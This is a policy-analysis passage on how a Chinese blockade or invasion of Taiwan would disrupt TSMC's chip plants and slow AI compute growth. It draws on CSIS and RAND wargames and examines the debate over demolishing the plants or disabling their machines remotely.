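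If Taiwan stored two more weeks of fuel and rationed electricity early, chip production would not halve until week 12. But if it went ahead with its plans to replace coal and nuclear power with gas and renewables, the shortage would become that severe in week 3. The calculation assumes that Taiwan's last nuclear plant is still running, but it closed in May 2025, which removed about 6% of generating capacity. The percentages in the table are therefore probably a little high.

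An airlift would not solve the problem. Keeping Taiwan's population at bare subsistence would take 860 flights a day, and electricity might still fall to 20% of normal because ordinary cargo planes cannot carry liquefied natural gas.

### The CSIS blockade games

In practice some ships would get through, and CSIS used the games to estimate how many. In 21 of them, its staff fixed each side's level of escalation and played 20 weeks, one week at a time. China's four levels were having its coast guard board ships, using submarines and mines, openly attacking ships offshore, and waging a wider war. The opposing levels ranged from Taiwan defending only its own waters to the United States striking the Chinese mainland. For each week, the staff calculated how many merchant ships were available, how many arrived, and how their cargo affected Taiwan's electricity and industry.

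These six games show how much the results varied:

| China | Taiwan and the United States | Electricity in Taiwan | Merchant shipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coast guard boards ships | Taiwan stays in its own waters | Below half from week 9 | 13% of ships get through |
| Coast guard boards ships | Taiwan's navy and air force attack the boarders | Lowest point 61% | Back to normal by week 14 |
| Submarines and mines | Taiwan fights alone | About a third by week 10 | Hundreds of ships lost |
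| Submarines and mines | US forces help near Taiwan | Back to 100% in week 7 | Very few ships lost |
| Open attacks offshore | US warships escort convoys | Lowest point 35%, normal by week 13 | 202 ships lost |
| Wider war, including strikes on Taiwan's power grid | US forces fight only near Taiwan | Zero in week 5, then 10% or less | 153 ships lost |

The first game is the most worrying for chip production, because China cut off most of Taiwan's fuel without firing a shot. Late in that game, the Taiwan team sent seven LNG tankers together to run the blockade. China seized five on the way in and the other two on the way out. Planes could have kept flying chips out, but the plants would have had too little power to make many more.

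When American forces hunted the submarines, Taiwan's coal never ran out, so its chip plants could probably have kept working. But in the worst week of the convoy battle, chip makers would have had a bit less than half their normal power by the model's rules. A real plant could not simply run at half speed, because its air filters and pumps have to stay on, so TSMC would more likely close some plants and keep others at full power.

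In the last game, fuel reached Taiwan but the damaged grid could not use it, so the chip plants would have remained without power even if no missile had hit them.

Outside experts played the other five games and could choose their own level of violence. Naval forces exchanged fire in all five. Two games became general wars, in which American missiles hit mainland China and Chinese missiles hit Guam and Japan. In a third, the United States refused to escort convoys and stopped Chinese shipping at distant straits, which turned the conflict into a contest of endurance. The fourth ended during ceasefire talks, after China offered to lift the blockade if Taiwan's president resigned and US forces left the island. In the fifth, China and Japan agreed to escort Taiwan's merchant ships together.

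Most teams were reluctant to escalate. They took small steps as signals, but the other side often misread these and responded with steps of its own.

The organizers told players to make the most effective moves they could, not to predict what real governments would do, so two general wars in five games do not mean a 40% chance of general war. Each game covered only three to five weeks and ended before the coal would have run out, so the games are better evidence of how a blockade might escalate in its first month than of how a long one would end.

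### AI chips during the blockade

If chip inventories ran out within weeks, as Bloomberg Economics expects, AI companies might notice the shortage a little later than other buyers, because the packaging plants finish their work about eight weeks before an accelerator ships. Accelerators that had already left Taiwan for assembly in Mexico or the United States would still reach data centers, but those still on the island would not.

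Meanwhile, Taiwan's plants could keep working and store their chips. If the blockade ended in week six, planes could carry the whole stock out within days, and AI companies would get nearly everything they had ordered about six weeks late. A blockade that ended before the plants stopped would therefore delay AI progress very little, but one that lasted a few weeks longer could delay it by months.

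This assumes that the plants have enough chemicals and gases. They need only small amounts, but some of these materials are hazardous, and civilian planes would need special permission to carry them. Cancian and his co-authors assume that either civilian or military aircraft could bring them in. If China closed the airspace completely, the plants would have to rely on their stocks, and running out of a single gas could stop them well before week 9. In a total blockade, week 9 is therefore about the latest that production would stop.

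In a leaky blockade, getting chips out should be easier than getting fuel in. Chips are small and valuable, the kind of cargo blockade runners have long preferred, and merchant ships returning from Taiwan to Japan would have plenty of room for them. LNG needs special tankers, which are scarce and easy to spot.

### Restarting idle plants

Some chip plants have recovered from sudden interruptions within days, while others have taken weeks. After a strong earthquake in April 2024, TSMC had more than 70% of its machines working within ten hours and all of them within three days. But in June 2019, a 13-minute power cut disrupted a large memory-chip site in Yokkaichi, Japan, for about a month. Samsung's plant in Austin, Texas, took about six weeks to return to near-normal output after it lost power in a winter storm in February 2021.

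A blockade would differ from all three cases. The plants would have weeks of warning, so engineers could stop feeding in new wafers, finish those that were nearly done and put the machines into standby. But every plant would stop at once, and for much longer. Clean rooms could become contaminated without steady power, and some chemicals would spoil. When the blockade ended, all the plants would need the same spare parts and specialists from companies such as ASML. The three earlier cases suggest that a restart after a short stop could take weeks rather than the months that Bloomberg Economics considers possible, but they are weak evidence about plants that have been idle for half a year.

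The plants can produce finished processors soon after the machines restart if the three months' worth of unfinished wafers inside have not spoiled. Otherwise, the first new processors take another three months.

To see how much these uncertainties matter, suppose the plants run for the first eight weeks of a total blockade and store what they make. In the good case, they restart within four weeks and all the unfinished wafers survive. In the bad case, the restart takes 13 weeks and all the unfinished wafers spoil, so another 13 weeks of output is lost.

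| Length of the blockade | Weeks idle during the blockade | Output lost, good case | Output lost, bad case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 0 | None | None |
| 12 weeks | 4 | 8 weeks | 30 weeks |
| 26 weeks | 18 | 22 weeks | 44 weeks |
| 52 weeks | 44 | 48 weeks | 70 weeks |

As a rough guide, each week of lost output puts AI compute up to a week behind its normal path. A 12-week blockade could delay it by two to seven months, and a half-year blockade by five to ten months. After 12 weeks, the condition of the plants and wafers would matter more than the length of the blockade.

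The plants could not easily make up the lost production afterward, because TSMC's most advanced lines already have more orders than they can fill. If the blockade also delayed TSMC's expansion, most of the delay to AI progress would persist.

### How long a blockade could last

Bloomberg's analysts doubt that a blockade would last a year, because of its economic cost and the risk of escalation. China would suffer too. The Taiwan Strait carried 58% of its seaborne imports in 2024, according to the CSIS study that IANS describes, and shipowners might avoid Chinese ports near the fighting. Taiwan's fuel stocks are also limited, so by week 9 of a total blockade it would have to live with a quarter of its electricity, accept China's terms or get help from the United States.

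There are also good reasons to expect a longer blockade. At the CSIS launch event, Jacob Heim of RAND pointed out that an invasion fleet must succeed quickly once it sails, but a blockading force can wait. China would not know how much hardship Taiwan was willing to bear, so it might have to continue the blockade indefinitely to find out. Mackenzie Eaglen of the American Enterprise Institute added that the American public would soon lose interest, which would help China.

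China could probably sustain a blockade for some time. In *How China Could Blockade Taiwan*, Lin, Hart and colleagues report that many of the experts they surveyed thought China could sustain major operations for at least six months. In the scenario Lin, Hart and colleagues find most plausible, China strikes Taiwan for a week, pauses to negotiate and is ready to continue the blockade for months.

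Past blockades often took years to work, as they did against the Confederacy and against Germany in the First World War, but neither depended on imported fuel as Taiwan does. A blockade of Taiwan is therefore more likely to force a quick decision, though that decision could be to fight.

Experts disagree about whether China would turn a failed blockade into an invasion. Lin and colleagues consider it possible. Eric Heginbotham, who co-wrote the CSIS wargame report, told FlightGlobal that it was "probably not going to happen", because China would have lost many of the ships and aircraft it would need to invade.

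A complete cutoff that lasts a year looks unlikely, but a leaky blockade could continue for a long time, as the closure of Hormuz has. If planes and coal ships mostly got through, AI progress would slow little. But if the power kept failing, each failure could spoil wafers and force another restart, so the plants might produce far less than one would expect from the average electricity supply.

### A bargain over chips

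The United States might also try to end the blockade by making a deal. In 2022, RAND ran an exercise in which American officials and companies that depend on chips responded to a Chinese quarantine of Taiwan. *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* (Martin, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) describes two versions. In one, Taiwan resisted and the supply of its most advanced chips almost disappeared. Because the organizers had ruled out war, the players had to either stop supporting Taiwan so that production could resume under Chinese control, or keep supporting it and accept an economic depression.

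In the other version, Taiwan accepted unification and its plants kept running. The companies wanted to keep buying from TSMC and worried more about American restrictions than about Chinese ownership, while the officials wanted to limit the risk immediately. The companies' reaction suggests that chip buyers would press Washington to settle, although the pressure may be weaker now that TSMC also makes advanced chips in Arizona.

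A deal could involve much less than unification. Lawfare's *America Needs a Single Integrated Operational Plan for Economic Conflict With China* describes a scenario in which Beijing offers a way out if Taipei hands over detailed customs data. Cancian and his co-authors suggest placing international observers in Taiwan's customs houses. China might also let some chips through without a deal, because its own factories need them. In the American Civil War, the Union let cotton through its blockade because northern mills depended on it.

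For AI, an early deal would restore chip supply fastest, especially if the plants had not yet stopped. But detailed customs data would show Beijing who was buying the most advanced chips, and a right to inspect cargo would let it hold up shipments again in the next dispute. Under full unification, the plants could lose access to American equipment. Bloomberg Economics notes that Washington might extend its export controls to the island if China controlled Taiwan's chip industry.

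Taipei would also have to agree, which is far from certain. When Taiwanese citizens played for Taiwan in the free-play games, they refused even to discuss concessions.

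## A short war confined to the western Pacific

An invasion would close Taiwan's ports and airports on the first day and could cut power to its chip plants soon afterward, while a blockade would take weeks to do the same. The interruption to the supply of AI chips would probably outlast the fighting, which might last only a few weeks.

### The CSIS invasion games

The most detailed public evidence on such a war comes from games that CSIS played in 2022 and set in 2026. *The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023) describes 24 runs of a Chinese landing on Taiwan. Each turn covered three and a half days. Players moved their forces, then used written rules and dice to decide the combat. Some rules were based on past operations such as the Normandy landings, and others on data about how often missiles work.

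Most runs covered about six turns, or three weeks. Each began with a bombardment that destroyed most of Taiwan's navy and air force within hours. Chinese troops always got ashore. The outcome then depended on whether they could capture a port or airport and keep it working before American, Japanese and Taiwanese attacks sank their supply ships.

In the three runs that used the assumptions the team thought most likely, they failed. Two of these runs were decided within about ten days, when the invaders had run out of supplies without taking a major city. In the third, China captured the port of Tainan, but American air strikes kept it closed, and the Chinese position was untenable after three weeks. Average losses in these base-case runs were heavy on all sides:

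| | Combat aircraft | Ships | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 270 | 17, including two aircraft carriers | About 7,000 casualties, of whom 3,200 killed |
| Japan | 112 | 26 | No figure |
| Taiwan | About half its air force | 26, its whole navy | 3,500 army casualties, about a third of them killed |
| China | About 160 | 138 | 7,000 casualties on land, 15,000 soldiers lost at sea, most of 30,000 survivors probably captured |

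Chinese missiles destroyed about 90% of the lost American, Japanese and Taiwanese aircraft while they were on the ground. More than half as many Americans died in three weeks as in 20 years in Iraq and Afghanistan.

About three quarters of the runs used assumptions that favored China, such as a late American entry or a slow Taiwanese response. The team also tried a few more extreme cases:

| Scenario | Length of play | Result | Share of Taiwan in Chinese hands at the end |
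|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 14 days on average | Two Chinese defeats, one stalemate going against China | 7% |
| Favorable to China | 21 days on average | A few Chinese defeats, otherwise stalemate | 17% |
| Favorable to Taiwan | 7 days on average | Chinese defeat | 2% |
| Taiwan fights alone | 70 days | China takes Taipei | 100% |
| US fights without its bases in Japan | About three weeks | Chinese victory | No figure |

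Cancian and colleagues judged that even a successful defense left Taiwan without electricity and basic services. In their war games, Chinese players bombed bridges and roads to keep Taiwanese troops away from the beaches. Some Taiwanese players wrecked their own ports and airfields so that China could not use them. This worked well militarily but destroyed facilities that Taiwan would need for trade after the war. The scoring did not count economic damage, so the games are much better evidence about ship losses than about how long power outages would last.

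### What the games took for granted

The most important assumption is that the United States joins the war immediately. When Taiwan fought alone, it lost after ten weeks. When American forces entered two weeks late, China had time to land many more troops.

American intervention is far from certain. Dobell (2026), in *What a Taiwan war would mean*, notes that Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, declared at an annual defense conference in Singapore in 2025 that America would go to war to stop an invasion of Taiwan, but did not mention the island at the 2026 conference.

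The CSIS games also assume that Taiwan resists, so they leave out the shortest possible war, in which Taiwan surrenders at once. Yet Beijing may hope for a quick surrender. Dobell cites a 2026 assessment by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, that China would aim to win in three days, before the United States could intervene. American forces might only need to prolong the fighting for a few weeks to deny China that victory.

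Other assumptions kept the war limited. The players could not use nuclear weapons or attack the continental United States, and the model left out possible fighting in the South China Sea. A game by the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, ended with nuclear strikes, and CSIS's *Wargaming and Scenarios* page lists a separate set of games from December 2024 on nuclear deterrence.

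American players usually made Japan's decisions too. Cancian and colleagues warn that a real Japanese government might hold back more of its forces to defend its own territory, and they were running separate games in Japan to learn what Japanese players would choose.

### A minor conflict and a major war

A short war need not involve an invasion. *If China Attacks Taiwan*, a German Marshall Fund study (Greitens, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), examines what China would lose in two different conflicts between 2026 and 2030. Its editor fixed the course and ending of both in advance so that specialists on the economy, the military and society could work from the same scenarios.

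The minor conflict lasts several weeks. China tries to quarantine Taiwan's main ports, and American warships escort merchant ships through without a fight. Dozens of Chinese and Taiwanese service members die in clashes before both sides back down.

The major war begins with an invasion and lasts several months. China withdraws after losing about 100,000 personnel, but keeps Kinmen and Matsu, small Taiwanese islands close to its coast. Taiwan loses 50,000 soldiers and 50,000 civilians, and the United States loses 5,000 service members and 1,000 civilians. These numbers were supplied with the scenario, so they cannot confirm the CSIS results.

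In their chapter on the economy, Logan Wright and Charlie Vest of Rhodium Group expect the minor conflict to do little immediate harm outside Taiwan, because companies hold enough chips for several weeks and already cope with interruptions from typhoons. Costs would jump when investors decided that a major war was coming, rather than rise steadily with each week of conflict.

AI companies could lose their air deliveries before that point. Wright and Vest note that insurers might withdraw war-risk cover for planes and ships, and that owners would then move them out of the area. Aircraft owners have been especially alert to the risk of losing planes since Russia seized more than 400 foreign-owned ones in 2022. Military transports could still carry the chips if someone arranged the flights.

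A major war would bring near-total embargoes on trade with China and sanctions on its financial system. Wright and Vest expect the world economy to split into a group aligned with the United States, a smaller one aligned with China, and countries that try to trade with both.

They see few realistic ways for a minor conflict to become a major war by accident, since leaders can always step back to limit the economic damage. The CSIS blockade games give some reason for doubt, because two of the five games in which players could escalate freely became general wars. But the players, unlike real leaders, did not have to live with a collapsing economy.

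### Wargames as evidence

Like the blockade games, the invasion games don't give the probability of each outcome. China clearly won only two of the 24 runs, but the team chose its assumptions to explore what mattered and ran the base case only three times. Testing every combination of assumptions would have taken more than 33 million runs.

A single assumption can also change the result. The United States had about 450 of its best long-range anti-ship missiles and fired all of them within the first week. In the base case, thousands of similar missiles designed for land targets could also hit ships. Nobody outside the military knew whether they could. When the team assumed they couldn't, the war became much longer and harder.

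Results from other games only partly match. The Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors military restraint, got similar results in earlier simulations, according to Responsible Statecraft's *War with China over Taiwan won't end well for anyone*. Classified Pentagon games have reportedly gone worse for the United States. Cancian and colleagues suggest that many of those games were designed to expose American weaknesses, or cover only the first few days, when China has the greatest advantage. That is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it because the games are classified.

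Past predictions about real wars also give reason for caution. Before the Gulf War of 1991, models predicted American casualties several orders of magnitude above the actual number. In early 2022, many analysts expected a quick and decisive Russian victory in Ukraine, but the war went on for years. Both mistakes came largely from misjudging how well an army would fight, which is also a major unknown for China and Taiwan.

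For AI, the most serious limit of these games is that they stop too early to show when Taiwan would start exporting again. The lengths in the table above cover only the period played, and the CSIS team thought a full campaign would generally take months. When someone at the launch event asked whether the games had covered a long blockade after a failed invasion, Mark Cancian replied that CSIS still needed to work on that, according to Naval News' *CSIS Wargame*. The German Marshall Fund's *A Failed Chinese Invasion of Taiwan Would Be Disastrous for Xi Jinping* notes that such exercises tend to focus on the first days or weeks and seldom examine the aftermath of a failed attack.

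### How long Taiwan would stay closed

Almost nothing would get in or out of Taiwan for at least as long as the fighting lasted, which could be a week, a few weeks or, in the German Marshall Fund's major war scenario, several months. In the CSIS war games, no cargo ship reached the island, and when one American team tried to send a brigade by air, China shot down two of its three battalions.

After a ceasefire, finished chips could leave before other goods. They need only a few planes, and engineers can often patch a bombed runway within days. Taiwan's main cargo airport, at Taoyuan, is in the north, and most of the Chinese landings in the war games were in the south.

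Fuel would take longer to arrive. In the games China laid minefields at both ends of the Taiwan Strait, and someone would have to clear them or find safe routes around them. Taiwan's gas terminals are on the west coast, facing China, and its largest is near Kaohsiung, a southern port that the invaders often tried to capture. Shipowners would also want insurance before sending scarce gas tankers into waters where the fighting might resume.

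Supplies from elsewhere in Asia would be in less danger if the war stayed limited. In the base case, South Korea stays out of the fighting, so its plants could keep making memory for AI accelerators. China bombed Japan in most of the runs, but it targeted air bases rather than the factories that supply chipmakers with chemicals and silicon wafers.

### Chip plants near the landing beaches

In 21 of the 24 runs, China landed in the south because Taiwan's defenses are strongest around Taipei. A southern landing would threaten the supply of AI chips because TSMC's largest site for 5- and 3-nanometer chips, the types in most current accelerators, is in Tainan, on the southwestern coastal plain. The average Chinese beachhead in the base case covered 2,600 square kilometers, more than the whole municipality of Tainan. TSMC's plants in Taichung, halfway up the west coast, and in Hsinchu, farther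 north, would be safer at first. When Taiwan fought alone, Chinese troops took about six weeks to reach Taichung.

The Tainan plants could hardly operate near a front line, even if no shell hit them. Engineers might be unable to reach them, and the plants would probably lose power and water. Plants farther north could also lose power if the grid failed across the island.

The losses would also depend on how the plants stopped. An invasion takes weeks to prepare, and in the CSIS base case China mobilizes 30 days before it attacks. TSMC could use that warning to shut down its machines in an orderly way and protect the unfinished wafers. But China might disguise its preparations as an exercise, and stopping production at every false alarm would be very expensive. If the power failed without warning, the plants could lose about three months of unfinished work.

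The following example shows how much this and the state of the grid could matter. It assumes three weeks of fighting and undamaged plants, and the other numbers are illustrative.

| Weeks of output lost | Good case | Bad case |
|---|---|---|
| Early shutdown before the attack | 1 | 0 |
| Fighting | 3 | 3 |
| Restoring power, water and fuel supplies | 4 | 26 |
| Restarting the machines | 4 | 13 |
| Replacing spoiled wafers | 0 | 13 |
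| Total | 12 | 55 |

The same three-week war could therefore put AI compute up to three months behind in one case and about a year behind in the other. A short war could easily be worse for AI than a blockade twice as long, since the six-week blockade in the earlier example did not reduce output at all.

The good case is possible because TSMC normally uses 8% of Taiwan's electricity, which even a half-repaired grid could supply if the government put chipmaking ahead of homes and other factories. That would be a hard choice after a war that had left millions of people without power.

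### Whether a quick end would bring exports back

If the invasion failed, Taiwan's government would want to resume exports as soon as it could, and its American customers would want the chips. The main obstacle would be any remaining threat from China. In the base case, China loses almost its entire landing fleet but keeps most of its air force, so it could continue to attack ships and airports. Trade would recover only if Beijing accepted a ceasefire and insurers believed it would last.

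Wright and Vest think financial markets could return to their earlier prices soon after a minor conflict, once a larger war looked less likely. Companies would be slower to trust Taiwan again and would face more pressure to move chip production elsewhere. If a short invasion had similar effects, AI developers would be able to raise money well before they could buy many chips.

A Chinese victory within days would probably do the least physical damage. The power grid might survive, and the plants could be ready to work within weeks. But American export controls could cut the plants off from equipment, as they could under a negotiated unification. If the United States also banned most trade with China, the ban would presumably stop American companies from buying chips made in a Taiwan under Chinese rule. American chip buyers would push for an exception, as they did in the RAND exercise on a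 quarantine, and Beijing could demand major concessions for agreeing to one.

A slower conquest would add a wrecked grid and damaged ports to these political problems, so the end of the fighting would do little to help AI progress in the first year.

A stalemate could leave Taiwan's chip plants divided between the two sides. In the runs that were moving in China's favor when play stopped, Chinese troops held, or were about to take, Tainan, Kaohsiung and much of the southern third of the island. A ceasefire along that line might let Taoyuan's airport and the Hsinchu plants reopen, but it would leave TSMC's most important site for AI chips on the Chinese side.

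## Loss of Taiwan's chip plants by destruction, disabling or seizure

In the examples so far, Taiwan's chip plants survive the conflict and export again once it ends. But fighting could damage the plants, Taiwan or the United States could demolish them, someone could disable their machines remotely, or China could capture them. In any of these cases, American AI developers would lose most of their supply of new accelerators, which might return within months or not for a decade.

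### Damage from the fighting

TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, told CBS that a war would destroy the company along with everything else, according to the Taiwanese site yam News (2026). Even if nobody targeted the plants, a missile aimed at a nearby air base or power station could miss and hit them.

How long a plant stays shut depends heavily on how badly it is damaged. A plant that lost only its power connection could restart within weeks or months, like one that a blockade had left idle. The machines are much harder to replace than walls or cables. Each of ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines is about the size of a city bus and costs more than 200 million euros, according to Taipei Times (2024). If a fire ruined a clean room full of them, TSMC would have to wait for ASML to build new ones.

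Even if the plants in Hsinchu survived fighting around Tainan, they could supply AI developers only if enough of Taiwan's packaging capacity survived too.

### Proposals to demolish the plants

Several prominent Americans have suggested that the United States would not let China take the plants in working order. Robert O'Brien, a national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term, said in 2023 that America and its allies would never let this happen. He compared the choice to Britain's attack on the French fleet in 1940, which killed more than 1,000 French sailors. Semafor's *The U.S. would destroy Taiwan's chip plants if China invades* (2023) notes that O'Brien did not confirm a plan. He later insisted that only the Chinese Communist Party would destroy TSMC.

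Elbridge Colby, who became the Pentagon's policy chief in 2025, wrote in 2023 that it would be "insane to let TSMC fall into China's hands untouched" and that the decision was not Taiwan's alone, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Trump's Undersecretary of Defense for Policy repeatedly said TSMC fabs should be destroyed if China invades Taiwan*. The same year, Congressman Seth Moulton said at a conference that one idea under discussion was to warn China that the United States would "blow up TSMC" if China invaded. He stressed that he was not endorsing the idea, according to FTV News (2023), but a shortened clip spread on Chinese social media without that context.

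Taiwan's government rejects the idea of the United States destroying the plants. In October 2022, Bloomberg cited an unnamed American official as saying the White House had a contingency plan to evacuate TSMC's engineers and destroy its plants. Taiwan News reported that Chen Ming-tong, then Taiwan's intelligence chief, denied that such plans were being prepared. The defense minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, said that none of the military's war games had included an evacuation of engineers. After Moulton's remark, Chiu added that the armed forces would not tolerate anyone bombing facilities in Taiwan (Taiwan News, May 2023). The commentator Brian Hioe pointed out that an American strike on the plants would be an act of war against Taiwan, which its military would resist (Hioe, 2023).

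Neither government has publicly adopted a demolition plan. Carrying one out could quickly destroy the machines at every major site, and replacing them would take years even if Taiwan won the war.

### The "Broken Nest" argument

The best-known case for threatening to demolish Taiwan's chip plants is *Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021), an article in the US Army War College's journal. It proposes that Taiwan convince Beijing that the plants would not survive an invasion, so that even a successful conquest would leave China worse off than peace. The article combines this threat with others, including guerrilla resistance and sanctions, and admits that none of them would be enough alone.

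McKinney and Harris start from the premise that the threat of American intervention no longer reliably deters China. They think China could probably conquer Taiwan even against American forces. A Chinese analyst with navy contacts told them that China aimed to succeed within 14 hours and expected the United States and Japan to need 24 hours to respond. Cliff (2022), a research professor at the Army War College, disputes their view in a podcast on the article. An earlier study by Cliff found that China could not conquer the island in the near term, and Cliff argues that the United States can maintain its ability to stop an invasion. The later CSIS games support Cliff's view if American forces join at once.

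The next premise is that Beijing weighs losses against gains and would give up an invasion if the losses were too great. Critics reply that China's claim to Taiwan has little to do with chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* (2023) argues that China would want Taiwan just as much if the island were poor and agrarian. Cliff adds that unification has such symbolic value to Chinese leaders that outsiders cannot calculate how much they would sacrifice for it.

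In *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence* (2024), McKinney answers that China has wanted Taiwan for 75 years but has not invaded, because the drawbacks outweighed the benefits. Chips now add to both. As evidence, McKinney cites Chen Wenling, a well-known Chinese economist who called in 2022 for seizing TSMC to protect China's industries. This reply shows that the plants could influence China's decision, but not that they would influence it much.

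McKinney and Harris also assume that losing TSMC would hurt China badly. They estimate that only 6% of the chips China used in 2020 were made domestically, so they expect its high-tech industries to stop in the middle of a war and suffer for years afterward. Eric Chan, a US Air Force strategist, objects that this loss would be small compared with China's other losses in a war. Cliff agrees, noting that China's exports to the United States and Japan alone were worth more than $600 billion a year, nearly 5% of its economy. China would probably lose that trade whether or not the plants were demolished.

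This objection has become stronger since 2021. American export controls have cut China off from TSMC's best AI chips, so Beijing has less to lose, as McKinney acknowledges. An invasion would also probably stop the plants anyway. Harris and McKinney write in Taiwan News that their threat would replace incidental disruption with certain destruction. The threat would therefore deprive China only of the chance to get the plants working again one day, which is worth much less than the full value of TSMC.

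Finally, China would have to believe the threat. McKinney and Harris suggest an automatic mechanism that would act once an invasion was confirmed, a public promise by Taiwan's leaders, and plans to give its chip engineers refuge abroad. They cite the precedent of Sweden, which threatened during the Second World War to destroy its iron mines if Germany invaded.

Most objections from Taiwan and its supporters concern this step. A reply in the same journal, quoted by Hunter (2023) in the Fortune article *After Israel and Ukraine*, criticizes the plan as an offer to "blow up the one industry that makes them economically relevant". CFR warns that talk of demolition helps Chinese propaganda and could weaken the Taiwanese public's will to fight. In 2023 China's foreign minister accused Washington of secretly preparing a "plan for the destruction of Taiwan". The National Interest's *Can America Prevent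 a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* adds that Taiwan needs chips to build missiles during a war.

Harris and McKinney reply that a war between the United States and China would harm the Taiwanese more than losing the plants would, and that they never proposed destroying anything in peacetime. Both points are fair, but Taiwan's repeated denials make the threat hard to believe, which is a serious problem because the strategy depends on certainty.

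An automatic mechanism for destroying or disabling the plants would also endanger AI progress. In the CSIS base case, the invasion fails within about three weeks, after which undamaged plants might restart within months. If the mechanism acted on the first day, the same war would set chip production back several years.

### Switching off the machines remotely

Bloomberg Law's *ASML, TSMC Can Disable Chip Machines If China Invades Taiwan* (May 2024) cites people familiar with the matter as saying that the two companies could disable the most advanced chipmaking machines. According to the longer version in Taipei Times, American officials had privately raised concerns with the Dutch and Taiwanese governments. ASML then assured Dutch officials that it could shut the machines off remotely, and the Netherlands ran simulations of an invasion to assess the risks.

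The people who described this capability were all anonymous, and ASML, TSMC and the Dutch ministry declined to comment. The report is plausible because ASML regularly updates and services its machines, but nobody has publicly shown that a shut-off would work in wartime. The report also covers only EUV machines, so a shut-off would not directly affect plants for older chips, which use other equipment.

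Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN that nobody could control TSMC by force and that an invasion would make its factory "non-operable". In Hunter's fuller account, Liu explained that TSMC depends on a constant connection with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States. Taipei Times treats the remark as a hint that any invader would find the machines out of order, but Liu's explanation makes it weak evidence that they can be switched off remotely.

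McKinney prefers this "soft kill" to demolition because it could stop all the machines at nearly the same time with less risk of an accident, and because a Dutch company's involvement makes the threat more believable. McKinney's main concern is that China might cut off the island's communications before anyone sent the command. Taiwan had 15 fiber-optic cables to the outside world, and its satellite backup was inadequate in 2024.

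Remote disabling might be reversible, which is its main advantage for AI. If the invasion failed, ASML could presumably switch the machines back on, and the plants would restart much as they would after a blockade. No public source confirms that ASML could do this, and machines that stood for months without power might need repairs first. If the invasion succeeded, ASML would leave the machines off, and the rest of the world would have to build new plants elsewhere.

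### Whether China could run captured plants

Taiwanese officials, including Chen Ming-tong, have long argued that TSMC would be useless to an invader. The claim is convincing for the first months after a capture, but less so for the following years.

EUV machines would probably fail first. They need so much maintenance that they soon stop working without ASML's spare parts, according to the people who spoke to Bloomberg. TSMC's staff do some of the routine work under joint service contracts, so they could keep a few machines going for a while by taking parts from others, but they could not do this for long across whole plants.

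Taiwan's plants use many kinds of foreign equipment besides EUV machines. CFR notes that the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA make machines that deposit very thin layers of material and find tiny defects. Washington could forbid them to supply or service the captured plants. Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, told Hunter that all of Taiwan's plants also need regular deliveries of gases and chemicals from abroad. Some of these materials come from Japan, which would probably join an embargo if it had fought in the war.

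Pham and Scholten (2026), in *The Chain of Peace*, argue that TSMC's dependence on foreign suppliers helps deter an invasion. If TSMC could make its best chips from Taiwanese inputs alone, its plants would be a reason to invade, because China could seize them and reach the technological frontier at once. In their view, Taiwan is protected because the plants fail if one irreplaceable supplier abroad stops delivering. This argument works only if Beijing expects an embargo to last, but in RAND's exercise, American companies preferred to keep buying from a TSMC under Chinese control.

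TSMC's reliance on foreign engineering software and machine updates is a less visible weakness. Existing programs might keep working on an unchanged production line, but they would help less with solving new problems or introducing the next generation of chips.

TSMC's staff might matter more than any of its machines. Getting a high share of working chips from each wafer depends on thousands of engineers who know the company's processes, and much of that knowledge is not written down. Some would flee, and others might refuse to cooperate or do only what they had to. But Taiwan has denied having evacuation plans, so most would probably still be on the island when the fighting ended.

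In August 2026, yam News described an essay by a Beijing-linked social media account on how to run TSMC after unification. The essay recommended protecting the company's independence and property, giving it access to the mainland market and sharing the benefits with ordinary Taiwanese. Such promises might persuade some engineers to stay after a peaceful unification, but they would be much less persuasive after a war that had killed thousands of people.

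McKinney is the main skeptic of the golden-hen argument. Chinese engineers have already surprised foreign experts by making advanced chips with an older generation of lithography machines. McKinney thinks that with whole plants to study and some of TSMC's staff to help, they would eventually find a good enough solution. This seems likely for the older production lines, perhaps within a year or two. For chips that need EUV, China would have to replace several foreign suppliers at once, which would probably take many years.

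Even a successful restart would do little for frontier AI under an embargo. China would use the chips itself, and American companies would lose access to them just as if the plants had been destroyed. If Washington instead allowed companies to supply the plants and buy from them, exports could resume within months. Capture therefore has a wider range of possible effects on AI than demolition does.

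### Taiwan's chips as a target in the AI race

*Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) argues that the AI race could make Taiwan's chip plants a reason to attack the island. People usually assume the plants protect Taiwan because everyone needs them, but American export controls give China less reason to keep the best chips flowing from Taiwan to the United States. If Chinese leaders came to believe that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage through AI, they might see taking Taiwan as a way to prevent that.

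They expect the United States to depend on Taiwan until at least 2030, but less so as TSMC's American plants open. Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, says TSMC plans to invest $250 billion in ten American plants. In their view, a Chinese leader who wanted to slow American AI by cutting off Taiwan's chips would therefore have more effect by acting early.

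Powers-Riggs and Bresnick raise several objections to their own argument. They think that politics will remain the main influence on China's decision and that AI will be at most an additional incentive. China's economy is weak, and its military has little combat experience and has gone through corruption scandals. Beijing may also doubt that AI will soon match human intelligence. It appears more interested in applying AI to industry and the armed forces than in racing to build the most powerful model.

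Another objection is that the United States would still have about seven times as much installed AI compute as China if deliveries from Taiwan stopped. China could catch up only by making or importing chips that did not depend on Taiwan. If its stock doubled every year while America's stayed the same, catching up would take almost three years. That estimate is optimistic for China, since American companies would still get some chips from Arizona and a war would bring tighter sanctions on Chinese chipmakers.

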